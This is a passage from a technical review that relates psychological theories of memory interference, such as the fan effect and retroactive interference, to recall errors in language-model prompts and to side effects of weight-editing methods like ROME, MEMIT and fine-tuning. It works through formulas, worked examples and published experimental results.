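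### Fan effects in a prompt

*Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test of the fan effect in language models. In one experiment, the researchers listed half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked models whether a given bird was on the list. They expected models to be less sure about typical birds, on the theory that typical items share more features with others and are easier to confuse. Of six models, only Mistral and SOLAR clearly showed this pattern, and only for birds missing from the list. SOLAR is built from Mistral, so the two results are not independent.

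A second experiment gave these two models 26 sentences patterned on those in Anderson's 1974 experiment. When a person-place pair was absent from the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability if the person appeared in more sentences. If the place appeared in more sentences, Mistral also gave "absent" a lower probability, though the effect was weaker, and SOLAR gave it a higher one. There was no reliable effect for pairs that were in the list.

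Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model can be nearly certain once it finds a pair, but is less certain after an unsuccessful search because it may have overlooked one. They also think their results match those from humans, who show a smaller fan effect for locations. SOLAR's result for places was reversed, which makes that match doubtful. The question also always named the place first and the person last, so word order could have produced the difference. The experiments measured probabilities after discarding those below a cut-off. Roberts and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect is large enough to cause wrong answers.

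Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's recognition accuracy for lists of 32 person-place pairs fell from 99.1% at a fan of 1 to 91.5% at a fan of 2. They then used invented names for objects and locations and raised the fan as high as 20. This test had 980 studied pairs in each prompt and 980 foils, which were new combinations of objects and locations that the model had seen in other pairs.

| | Fan of 1 | Fan of 20 |
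|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs correctly accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Foils wrongly accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |

A higher fan made new combinations of familiar parts seem studied to GPT-4.1, but the model still recognised the pairs it had studied. ACT-R predicts that evidence for studied facts weakens as fan rises, but GPT-4.1's log-odds of answering "yes" to studied pairs rose from about 6.6 to 8.3. Cao and colleagues therefore favour global matching, a family of theories in which an item's familiarity is the sum of its similarity to everything in memory. Under these theories, a foil becomes more familiar with each studied pair that contains one of its parts. They could also explain Roberts and colleagues' result, since both experiments found the effect in items that were not on the list.

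Results from human experiments do not decide between the theories. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as fan increased from 1 to 4, but correct acceptances did not consistently fall. In Wickelgren and Corbett's 1977 data, correct acceptances fell as well, from 98% to 90%.

The GPT-4.1 test also has a problem at its highest fan level. Cao and colleagues describe 20 objects and 20 locations at each level, which allow only 400 pairs. At a fan of 20, the model would have studied all of them, leaving no foils of the kind described. However, false acceptances began to rise at a fan of 3, where most pairs were unused, so the trend does not depend on the highest level. False acceptances also rose from 13% to 65% during the test, as earlier questions accumulated in the prompt. Anything that adds familiar names seems to have a similar effect.

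### Competition among intact copies

Attention can produce interference without damaging anything. It gives each earlier position a score and then a weight proportional to the exponential of that score. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, analyse a simplified one-layer transformer that copies a value with a probability equal to its weight. Suppose the current value has score s꜀, and k old values all have score sₒ. If the scores are not rescaled, then

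ln(P(current) / P(any old value)) = s꜀ − sₒ − ln k

If the current value leads by 3, the model chooses it 95% of the time against one old value, 50% against 20 and 6% against 299. Every value is still in the prompt, but the old ones together draw more attention as their number grows. The term −ln k has the same form as the −ln(fan) in ACT-R's rule. Plotted against the logarithm of k, the probability of choosing the current value follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle, which could account for much of Wang and Sun's log-linear decline.

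Interference also appeared in Dense Passage Retrieval, a document search system that turns a question and a set of passages into vectors and returns the passage that matches best. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that its accuracy fell from 94% with one sentence per person to 76%, 58% and 45% with two, four and eight sentences. All the sentences were still in the index, so competition at retrieval was enough to cause the errors.

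Guo, Fang and colleagues also tested whether real models still represent the current value when they answer with an old one. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on long prompts without repeated updates but made many errors when the prompt contained old values as well as the current one. In 331 of 333 errors, it returned an old value of the right variable. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the current value from the model's final internal state in dialogues about changing preferences. When Qwen gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 82%. With randomly reassigned labels, the probability was between 3% and 6%.

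A probe can find information that the model does not use, so they also changed the attention scores, raising them for the current value and lowering them for old ones. Accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 42% to 89%, and every answer that had been right stayed right. A cruder version of the method corrected only 13 of 491 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-14B. The method needs a separate program to identify the current value first, so it is more a test of the cause than a practical remedy. The Llama result supports McGeoch's view that the right response is still in memory but loses to competing responses.

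Newer models handle simple updates much better. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly when the prompt contained 256 old values, while GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of them. But newer models still make many errors on harder logs. After reading 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. These failures may come more from the difficulty of tracking each operation than from competition between values.

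### Do first values survive through consolidation?

Chattaraj and Raj link the better recall of first values to consolidation, the process by which a new human memory becomes harder to disrupt. They suggest that later values partly overwrite earlier ones and that larger models have more capacity to keep the values apart.

This account does not work for a standard language model reading a prompt. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors for "visual art: impressionism" at the top of the prompt are the same whether 2 or 299 updates follow. Later text cannot weaken or stabilise them, and the weights do not change either. So the error must occur when the model retrieves the first value. Larger models may be better at picking it out.

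The backward-looking design also offers another reason for the advantage of early text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that each layer mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the first tokens can reach the answer by many routes. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calculates the effect for an idealised network in which each position averages equally over itself and everything before it. After H layers, the influence of a token at relative position x, where 0 is the start of the prompt and 1 the end, is

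(ln(1/x))ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

With one layer, all positions have equal influence, but with three, a token 1% of the way into the prompt has about 44 times the influence of a token halfway through. This bias exists before any training. Real transformers also carry each position's own vector forward from layer to layer, which reduces the bias. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that attention in large modern models does not collapse onto the first token as the simplest theory predicts.

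Position bias is not a complete explanation. In the experiments by Guo, Fang and colleagues, wrong answers tended to be the most recent of the old values. Wang and Sun found that errors were close to the latest value at first, then shifted to much earlier values as updates accumulated. Chattaraj and Raj did not examine attention inside their models and accept that one mechanism with two bottlenecks could explain their results.

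### Why the results transfer poorly to edits

When a prompt gives competing values for the same fact, each value has its own vectors and attention selects among them, so the old value is still present. A knowledge edit changes weights that many facts share. The old fact may no longer exist in a form that attention could select, so its survival has to be tested. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) interprets forgetting after weight updates as lost access, based on indirect evidence that the probability of one statement per fact stayed high. The experiments did not show that the forgotten facts were recoverable.

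A later edit can change the same weights that hold an earlier one, whereas later lines in a prompt leave the first line unchanged. Good recall of the first values in a prompt is therefore no reason to expect early edits to survive a long series. The fan experiments also do not show whether edits fail more often for subjects with many facts, because they tested only whether the model recognised those facts and did not try to replace them. The same caution applies to experiments on retrieval-induced forgetting that keep their word lists in the prompt.

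In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) compared training a model on 1,320 short texts with putting the same texts in its prompt. One text linked joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as a colour for polluted water. Across the texts, the less probable a keyword was under the model before training, the further it spread into unrelated answers. This relationship was much weaker when the texts were in the prompt, though it remained visible for some keywords.

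## Why would facts stored in weights interfere?

A feed-forward block uses the same matrix for every fact, so changing the matrix for one fact can change what the block returns for others. The size of that change can be calculated in the linear associative memory, a simple model from the early 1970s. Meng and colleagues built ROME on this model.

### Many facts in one matrix

A feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to get its neurons' activations, and multiplies these by a second matrix, W. For a given subject, the list of activations is the key, k, and the output Wk is the value, v. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the multiplication by W as each neuron adding a fixed vector, its column of W, multiplied by its activation.

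The simplest way to store facts in W is to multiply each value by its key and add up the products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Each product vkᵀ is a table whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th number of v times the c-th number of k. To recall fact j, the network multiplies W by that fact's key:

Wkⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ·kⱼ) + the sum of vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ) over all other facts i

The dot product kᵢ·kⱼ multiplies two keys entry by entry and adds up the results. If every key has length 1, the first term is the right value. The rest is crosstalk, which disappears if the keys are orthogonal (at right angles), because their dot products are then zero. Suppose "Space Needle" has the key (1, 0) and the value "Seattle", while "Big Ben" has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value "London". The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so the key for the Space Needle returns "Seattle" at full strength plus "London" at 0.6.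 "Seattle" is still the stronger of the two, but by a smaller margin than it would be without crosstalk.

Training can remove this crosstalk. Meng and colleagues treat W as the matrix that brings the outputs for all stored keys as close as possible to their values. In the example, W = v₁(1, −0.75) + v₂(0, 1.25) returns both values exactly, although the keys still overlap. The overlap matters again when someone changes one fact without solving for the others. If we add the outer product of any vector and the first key to this W, the output for the Space Needle changes by the whole vector and the output for Big Ben changes by 60% of it.

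### How much of an edit spills onto another fact

If kₑ is the edited key and vₑ its new value, ROME's formula for the changed matrix Ŵ is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

C is a table of how strongly each pair of neurons tends to be active together, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. The inverse of C steers the change away from patterns of activity that are common in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by kₑ gives Wkₑ + (vₑ − Wkₑ) = vₑ, so the edit is exact at this layer.

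Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what the same change does to any other key kⱼ:

Ŵkⱼ − Wkⱼ = p(kₑ, kⱼ) · (vₑ − Wkₑ), where p(kₑ, kⱼ) = (kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The edit changes the other fact's value by p times the change it makes to the edited fact's value, where p is the overlap of the two keys after whitening. Whitening is a rescaling that makes all directions of activity equally common. For example, the keys (3, 1) and (3, −1) point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8. If they are the only keys in the memory, C has 18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ = 9/18 − 1/2 = 0. The large first entry is the same in both keys, so it does not distinguish the facts. Whitening shrinks it relative to the second entry, which makes the two keys orthogonal.

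The formula divides by the length of the edited key, so the overlap between two facts depends on which one is edited, and they need not damage each other equally. In GPT-2 Small, Hu and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.98 from the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky to the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky and 0.87 the other way.

Now suppose that an edit adds 10 points to the score of "Paris" for the Space Needle, and that later layers pass on changes in proportion. Four other subjects are in Seattle, and "Seattle" leads "Paris" by a different margin for each:

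| Overlap with the edited key | Lead of "Seattle" before the edit | Points added to "Paris" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 6 | Answer flips to Paris |
| 0.3 | 5 | 3 | Seattle survives with a lead of 2 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 6 | Seattle survives with a lead of 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | Answer flips to Paris |

Whether a fact flips depends on how strongly it is held as well as on overlap, so a weakly held fact can change while a closer but better-known one survives. A test that only counts wrong answers misses the two surviving facts, even though the next edit could easily flip either one. For a subject that really is in Paris, the same spillover would strengthen the right answer, as Osgood's surface predicts for similar cues with identical responses.

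The formula also covers recovery of the old answer. Suppose that "Seattle" led "Paris" by 5 points for the Space Needle before the edit, and that the edit added 10 points to "Paris", which now leads by 5 on the original prompt. If another prompt mentions "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair" and its key overlaps the edited one by only 0.4, "Paris" gains 4 points and "Seattle" still wins. Low overlap protects neighbouring facts, but it also lets the old answer return when a prompt describes the same subject differently.

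The spill formula follows from matrix multiplication, so it applies to an edited layer no matter where the model originally stored the fact. The effect on the final answer is uncertain because later layers can amplify or dampen the change. MEMIT also edits several layers, so its changes to earlier layers alter the keys that reach later ones.

### Two edits that share one key

ROME takes its key at the last token of the subject, so words after the subject cannot affect the key. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle opened in the year" therefore produce the same key, with an overlap of 1. Hu and colleagues measured an overlap of 1.00 for two sentences about where the University of Washington is.

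Suppose an engineer first edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, giving "Paris" a lead of 5 points, and then changes the tower's opening year. ROME's search for the second value does not protect the first edit. If the second value lowers "Paris" by 6 points, the first edit is lost, because an overlap of 1 passes on the whole change. With an overlap of 0.3, "Paris" would lose only 1.8 points and keep its lead.

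The two edits still conflict in a single MEMIT batch if the method has computed a separate value for each. One key cannot return two values, so the best-fitting matrix returns something in between. Under this memory model, edits to the same subject should therefore disturb one another most.

### What a long series of edits adds up to

After n edits, the spills onto an untouched fact j simply add up:

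total change = p(k₁, kⱼ)δ₁ + p(k₂, kⱼ)δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)δₙ

where δᵢ is the change in value that edit i made to its own fact. For a fact that is itself one of the edits, only the later edits count. In a series of 1,000, the first edit receives 999 spills and the last receives none.

Hu and colleagues state that this interference grows linearly until the model fails. They also measured the overlaps between 128 CounterFact facts in 11 models of up to 13 billion parameters. The overlaps averaged about zero; most were very small and a few were large. Linear growth does not fit these measurements well, because if positive and negative spills are equally likely and independent, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of n.

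The difference is large, as the table below shows for edits that each change their own answer by 10 points and overlaps with a standard deviation of 0.05. A typical spill is then half a point. The second column is for overlaps that average zero, the third shows the extra drift if they average 0.005 instead, and the last is for spills that all shift an answer in the same direction.

| Number of edits | Independent spills | Drift from a mean overlap of 0.005 | All spills in one direction |
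|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |

Even a small average overlap eventually outweighs the random part. Linear growth is therefore plausible when the edits concentrate on one kind of fact and push toward the same answer, such as thousands of edits that move American landmarks to France. For a mixed series of edits, square-root growth is the better first guess. The model would still fail eventually, but tolerating ten times as much interference would allow a hundred times as many edits, compared with ten times as many under linear growth.

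Hu and colleagues applied a long series of ROME edits to GPT-J until it lost unrelated facts. The model's confidence in the correct answers fell as edits accumulated, but they did not fit a growth law to the decline. Earlier damage could also lead to more damage, because ROME computes each change from the current weights. Once earlier edits have distorted the output for a subject, the next edit to that subject may need a larger change.

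*On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) defines the noise that each edit receives from all the others and tracks it over sequences of MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B. Editing performance fell as the average noise rose. This fits the interference model, but anything else that worsens with the number of edits would produce the same pattern.

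The largest overlaps that Hu and colleagues report are weak evidence about ordinary edits. In the first layer of GPT-J, Mayakovsky and Bukovsky have an overlap of 1.00, and so do "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1". A simpler explanation than Hu and colleagues' view that the facts are closely related is that the names in each pair end in the same token. GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, so the first feed-forward block receives only the last token of a name, and two names that share that token give it the same input. After such pairs, the list of GPT-J's highest overlaps drops from 1.00 to 0.13. ROME and MEMIT edit later layers, where attention has already added information from the rest of the name.

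### Training and unlearning by gradient

Fine-tuning and most unlearning methods do not solve for a new matrix. They take many small steps along the gradient, which lists how the prediction error L changes as each weight changes. For a small step of size η that trains the model on fact A, the error on another fact B changes by about

−η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

where ∇L_A and ∇L_B are the gradients for the two facts. If their inner product is positive, learning A also improves B. If it is negative, learning A damages B. Gradient ascent reverses the step and so reverses the sign. With η = 0.01 and an inner product of 5, a training step on A lowers the error on B by about 0.05, while a step that unlearns A raises it by the same amount. Gradient ascent should therefore do most harm to the facts that training on A would have helped most.

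Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, split this effect into two factors for a linear memory. When the model trains on a new fact with key kₑ and answer a, the score of any answer y to another question changes by

η × [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] × (kₑ · kⱼ)

Here u(y) is the output direction that raises the score of y, and ū is the average of these directions, weighted by the model's current probabilities for the new fact. The first bracket determines which answers' scores rise and which fall. The second bracket is the overlap of the keys, without ROME's whitening.

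At the start of training on "Space Needle, Paris", the model still predicts "Seattle", so ū is close to the direction for "Seattle". The step raises "Paris" and lowers "Seattle", and it does the same for Pike Place Market in proportion to how much the market's key overlaps with the Space Needle's. If an engineer instead uses gradient ascent to make the model unlearn the Space Needle's true location, "Seattle" also falls for the market, even though no new answer replaces it.

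Fine-tuning's lack of whitening may help explain why it changed more neighbouring facts than ROME did in the CounterFact tests. For the keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), a gradient step that changes one key's output changes the other's by 80% as much, while ROME leaves the other unchanged. The formula for error can also understate the risk to well-known facts. When a model is almost certain of an answer, the gradient for that fact is close to zero, and so is the inner product. The answer's score still shifts, and enough shifts can eliminate its lead over other answers.

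For M new facts, Kaplan and colleagues find that the random part of the disturbance has a typical size proportional to

η √(M × mean squared overlap / d)

where d is the number of dimensions in a key. A stored fact becomes likely to flip when this disturbance is large compared with its lead. By this formula, 100 new facts with an overlap of 0.5 do as much damage as 10,000 with an overlap of 0.05. The growth again follows the square root of the number of facts, but the derivation assumes that the new answers all differ. If many new facts share an answer, their pushes can add up in one direction.

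Kaplan and colleagues offer the formula as a guide to which facts are affected more, and do not expect it to give exact rates. The formula holds for small steps with fixed keys, but long training changes the keys.

### Does the account depend on superposition?

Hu and colleagues attribute overlap to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Three neurons can represent three features in orthogonal directions. Representing six requires directions that are not all orthogonal, so activity for one feature registers slightly as activity for others. A space with thousands of dimensions has a very large number of nearly orthogonal directions, so each extra feature adds little interference.

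Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, studied how many random key-value pairs a matrix with d rows and d columns can store. They proved that for large d, the matrix can return the right answer for all n pairs when d² exceeds about 2n ln n, and that no matrix can when d² is below that threshold. For d = 1,000, the limit is about 46,500 pairs, although only 1,000 keys can be exactly orthogonal.

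The factor ln n arises because the right answer must outscore every wrong one. In the rough version of the argument, the right answer scores about 1, and each wrong answer has a random score with mean zero and standard deviation √n/d. The highest of n such scores is about √(2n ln n)/d, which must stay below 1.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same limit by a different method. They found that the best matrix at the limit scores each right answer just above its strongest competitor. A nearly full memory can therefore recall every fact correctly and still have almost no margin for an edit. Neither paper establishes how close language models come to this limit.

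Late in 2026, several studies questioned whether networks pack unrelated features together. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata (2026) of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also describes neurons as units that people can explain concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

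These findings don't change the spill formula, because a key is a pattern across many neurons. Suppose the Space Needle and Pike Place Market each activate ten neurons equally and share six of them, including one for Seattle and one for tourist attractions. Their keys then have a cosine of 0.6, even though each neuron represents only one concept. If an edit spreads its change equally over the Space Needle's ten neurons, six tenths of the change also reaches Pike Place Market, as in the first row of the table above.

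Even a neuron with one clear function can serve unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Changing that neuron's output could affect both answers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Larger models still use many neurons at a time, so their keys are likely to share some. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If two keys each used a random fifth of the neurons, about a fifth of the neurons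 used by one would also be used by the other, though positive and negative products in the overlap could cancel.

Whitening doesn't always remove all overlap either. If the keys are independent, with no more keys than neurons, and C is computed from exactly those keys, every whitened overlap is zero, as in the two-key example. With more keys than neurons, some overlap must remain, even if each neuron has a clearly defined role. Each feed-forward block of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and ordinary text produces far more than 6,400 distinct keys.

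The new evidence weakens Hu and colleagues' claim that superposition is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail. They count any overlap above zero as superposition, so their measurements cannot distinguish unrelated facts packed together from related facts that share meaningful neurons. If Cammarata is right, most of the larger overlaps should be between related facts, and an edit's side effects should mainly affect facts related to the edited one.

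The effect of model size is also less certain than it appears. Hu and colleagues concluded that larger models have less superposition because their overlaps had higher kurtosis, meaning that the values cluster more sharply around a peak, with a few far out. But kurtosis doesn't measure how large the overlaps are, since it would stay the same if every overlap doubled. The damage from a long series of edits depends on the average squared overlap, which has to be measured separately.

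### Where the geometry matches the psychology

Retroactive interference has a direct counterpart in model editing. Later edits change the output for earlier ones in proportion to their overlap, so damage should increase with similarity and with the number of later edits. Matrix algebra alone therefore gives two of the predictions drawn from human memory, that edits damage similar facts most and that a long series of edits damages the earliest ones most. Confirming either prediction would not show that the psychology adds anything.

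Proactive interference has no such counterpart in ROME, because each new edit starts from the current output and moves it to the new value, whatever earlier edits have done. The last edit in a series is exact for its own key, and keys close to it receive nearly the same correction.

The timing also differs, because McGeoch's theory places the loss at recall, whereas an edit does its damage when it changes the weights. ROME's change, vₑ − Wkₑ, subtracts the old output for the edited key and adds the new one, which is closer to what psychologists call unlearning. Answers still compete when the model responds, but the edit has already changed the weights that determine their scores. A different cue can help only if its key overlaps less with the edited one, or if another part of the model still holds the old fact.

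Cue overload corresponds to two different things in a network. When many subjects have similar keys, each edit exposes more facts to side effects, much as a category name becomes a poorer cue when it covers more words. When many facts belong to one subject, they share a key, and its value is a single vector that has to encode them in different directions. Editing one fact puts all the others at risk, but the formula contains no term for their number, and ROME still writes the new value exactly. ACT-R's fan rule instead predicts that the new answer will be harder to establish as the subject's fan rises. In this simple geometry, a similar effect could arise only if the new value, which has to preserve the subject's general description, became harder to find.

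## Do edits fail more often when a subject carries many facts?

ACT-R's fan rule predicts that an edit will succeed less often when the model already holds many facts about the edit's subject. Most experiments that seem to test this instead count the edits researchers make to one subject, or the number of similar subjects and sentences nearby. These counts can differ widely from the number of facts the model holds about the subject. For example, an engineer might edit one fact about Napoleon when the model holds hundreds.

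With some methods, edits fail much more often when several of them share a subject. There is weaker evidence that edits fail more often when the model already stores many facts about the subject.

### Several edits to one subject

In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to edit CounterFact facts in GPT-J. They kept the total number of edits constant but made one, two or three per subject. With more edits per subject, the model favoured the new answers over the old ones less often, on both the original prompts and paraphrases. Its answers about neighbouring facts and its ability to predict ordinary text stayed the same, so general damage does not explain the failures.

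CounterFact averages only 1.1 facts per subject, so Duan and colleagues built a test called S2RKE from the YAGO knowledge base. It contains 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, with 3 to 13 facts per subject and an average of 4.9. For the 2012 film *Double Xposure*, the edits change the location from China to Głogów County, the year to 1910 and the length from 6,300 to 7,200 seconds.

Duan and colleagues then tested six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B: ROME, MEMIT, MEND, fine-tuning, PMET and KN. PMET is a relative of MEMIT that also takes attention into account when it computes a new value, and KN changes individual neurons linked to a fact. Each comparison used the same number of edits, either all to one subject or each to a different subject, and they repeated it 30 times with different facts. The score was the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood success.

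ROME, MEMIT and PMET scored far lower when all the edits shared a subject. The other three methods' scores hardly changed, but they were lower to begin with and so had less room to fall. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found that KN produced the new answer on only 2.3% of CounterFact prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 55.6% for MEND and 99.9% for both ROME and MEMIT.

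Duan and colleagues compared sequences whose first and last edits had the same subject with sequences whose first and last edits had different subjects. The first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject. This retroactive interference supports the prediction that later edits hurt earlier ones most when they share a subject. But the effect doesn't require edits to be made one after another. In a simpler test with two edits to GPT-J, the edit listed first also failed more often when MEMIT made both at once.

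### How a shared key causes the failures

PMET takes its key at the subject's last token, as ROME and MEMIT do. In the two-edit test, the cosine similarity between the keys was close to 1 when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning isn't limited to that token, because its gradient comes from every token in the prompt, including those that express the relation.

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They collected 100 facts about people from Wikidata, each with a different relation, such as father or doctoral advisor. In one version of the dataset, every fact was about "John Smith". In the other, each fact had a different person as its subject, while the relations and answers stayed the same. They made all 100 edits in one batch, with these success rates:

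| Model | MEMIT, 100 people | MEMIT, John Smith only | Fine-tuning, 100 people | Fine-tuning, John Smith only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 23% | 26% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 38% | 73% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 23% | 28% |

MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with just two edits to facts about John Smith and fell below 50% with ten. Fine-tuning's success rate changed little, even in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, where it was high enough for a large drop to be visible. This makes it less likely that the methods Duan and colleagues found unaffected were too weak to get worse. But fine-tuning also changed most of the unrelated answers in those two models, so it is not a better editor overall.

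Dai, Ji and colleagues (*EAMET*, 2025) found a similar decline in much larger batches. They made 10,000 zsRE edits at once in Llama-2-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then grouped the results by the number of edited facts per subject. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer became the model's top answer. The accuracy of existing methods clearly fell as the number of facts per subject rose, while that of their own method, EAMET, remained stable. The groups contained different facts, so harder questions could explain some of the decline. The John Smith comparison avoids this problem by using the same relations and answers throughout.

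Dai and colleagues also analysed how edits in a batch mix. After the batch, the change in the layer's output for one edit's key is a weighted sum of the changes that all the edits asked for:

Δkᵢ = βᵢ₁r₁ + βᵢ₂r₂ + … + βᵢₙrₙ

Here Δ is the change to the weights, kᵢ is the key of edit i, and rⱼ is the change in output that edit j needs. Ideally βᵢᵢ would be 1 and every other βᵢⱼ would be 0. Each additional edit to the same subject lowers βᵢᵢ and raises βᵢⱼ for the other edits to that subject. When edits i and j are to different subjects, βᵢⱼ is close to 0 because their keys are nearly orthogonal.

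If m edits share exactly the same key, and the method gives them much more weight than the old facts, each β is about 1/m, so the layer returns the average of the m requested changes. Suppose that "Seattle" leads "Paris" by 5 points for the Space Needle, that an edit is meant to give "Paris" 10 more points, and that other edits do not affect either city's score. On its own, the edit puts "Paris" ahead by 5. If the batch also contains an edit to the tower's height, "Paris" gains only 5 points and ties. With a third edit, to the tower's architect, "Paris" gains 3.3 points and "Seattle" stays ahead. Two edits can therefore be enough to cause failures, as Dong and colleagues observed.

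### Facts the model already holds

Ma and colleagues ran the closest test of the fan rule. They grouped CounterFact edits by the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, and separately by its monthly Wikipedia page views. With ROME and MEMIT, success on the original prompts stayed high and fell only slightly as links increased. On paraphrases, success for the subjects with the most links was about 21% below average for ROME and 13% below for MEMIT. The drops for the most-viewed subjects were smaller, at 14% for ROME and 11% for MEMIT.

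Wikidata links are a rough measure of how many facts a model holds about a subject. *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.61 between the number of facts a model produced about a person and the number in Wikidata. Ma and colleagues' result therefore fits the fan rule.

However, models also tend to know facts about well-connected subjects better. Llama-2-7B recalled only 57% of the CounterFact answers before editing, even after seeing examples of the task. For 16% of the CounterFact edits, the old answer was no more probable than the false one meant to replace it. An edit to an obscure subject may have little to overcome. For a well-known subject, the old answer starts out more probable relative to the new one, so it can return when the edit only partly affects a paraphrased prompt. This difference would produce the same pattern even if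 the number of facts had no effect, and Ma and colleagues did not compare subjects whose old answers were equally strong.

An experiment that didn't edit the weights also suggests that the strength of the old answer matters. *LMEnt* (2025) put a false fact, such as Rome being the capital of France, in the prompt of a 1-billion-parameter model. The model was more likely to keep giving its original answer when the subject and that answer had often appeared together in training.

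Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, found the opposite trend on paraphrases. They grouped facts by how many biomedical documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. ROME succeeded on about 98% of the original prompts for both the rarest facts (fewer than 10 documents) and the most common (at least 1,000). On paraphrases, its success rose from 68.4% for the rarest facts to 72.5% for the most common.

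The kind of edit probably explains the difference. Ma and colleagues replaced true answers with false ones, whereas Yi and colleagues edited in true medical facts. A model trained on thousands of papers that state a fact already favors the right answer, so the edit reinforces an existing association. Popularity should then make the edit more likely to succeed, just as more practice on the same pair helps people remember it.

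Yi and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty with rare facts to questions that have several right answers. Hypertension, for example, is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. This case is closer to cue overload than the case of a subject with many unrelated facts, because the same subject and relation cue all three answers. But their test accepts only one answer per question, so a model that gives another correct answer fails.

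*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) used MEND to edit facts at different levels of a hierarchy of topics. Edits usually succeeded more often at the bottom than at the top. In biology, with a training size of 1,000, success was 38.9% at the top, 35.1% in the middle and 46.2% at the bottom. The difference between top and bottom is consistent with the fan rule, since a topic near the top has more facts below it, but the rule does not explain why edits in the middle usually did worse than those at the top. Facts at the top are also more general, which could itself make them harder to change.

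Some studies measure the popularity of the answer instead. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 2 to 31 billion parameters on false facts, then checked other facts connected to the changed ones in a knowledge graph. In all four models, correct answers were more likely to become wrong if many facts in the graph shared them. But a question does not contain its answer, so the number of facts with the same answer does not measure how overloaded the cue is. The experiment also measured side effects, whereas the fan rule predicts whether the edit itself will succeed.

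### Similar facts nearby

A model could also answer questions about a subject less accurately because it has learned about many similar subjects. Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, looked for this effect in an unedited Qwen2.5-7B. They asked it 14,267 questions from PopQA, a dataset about both famous and obscure subjects. They then used a separate model to turn text into vectors, and counted how many of 20,000 sampled Wikipedia sentences were close to each question.

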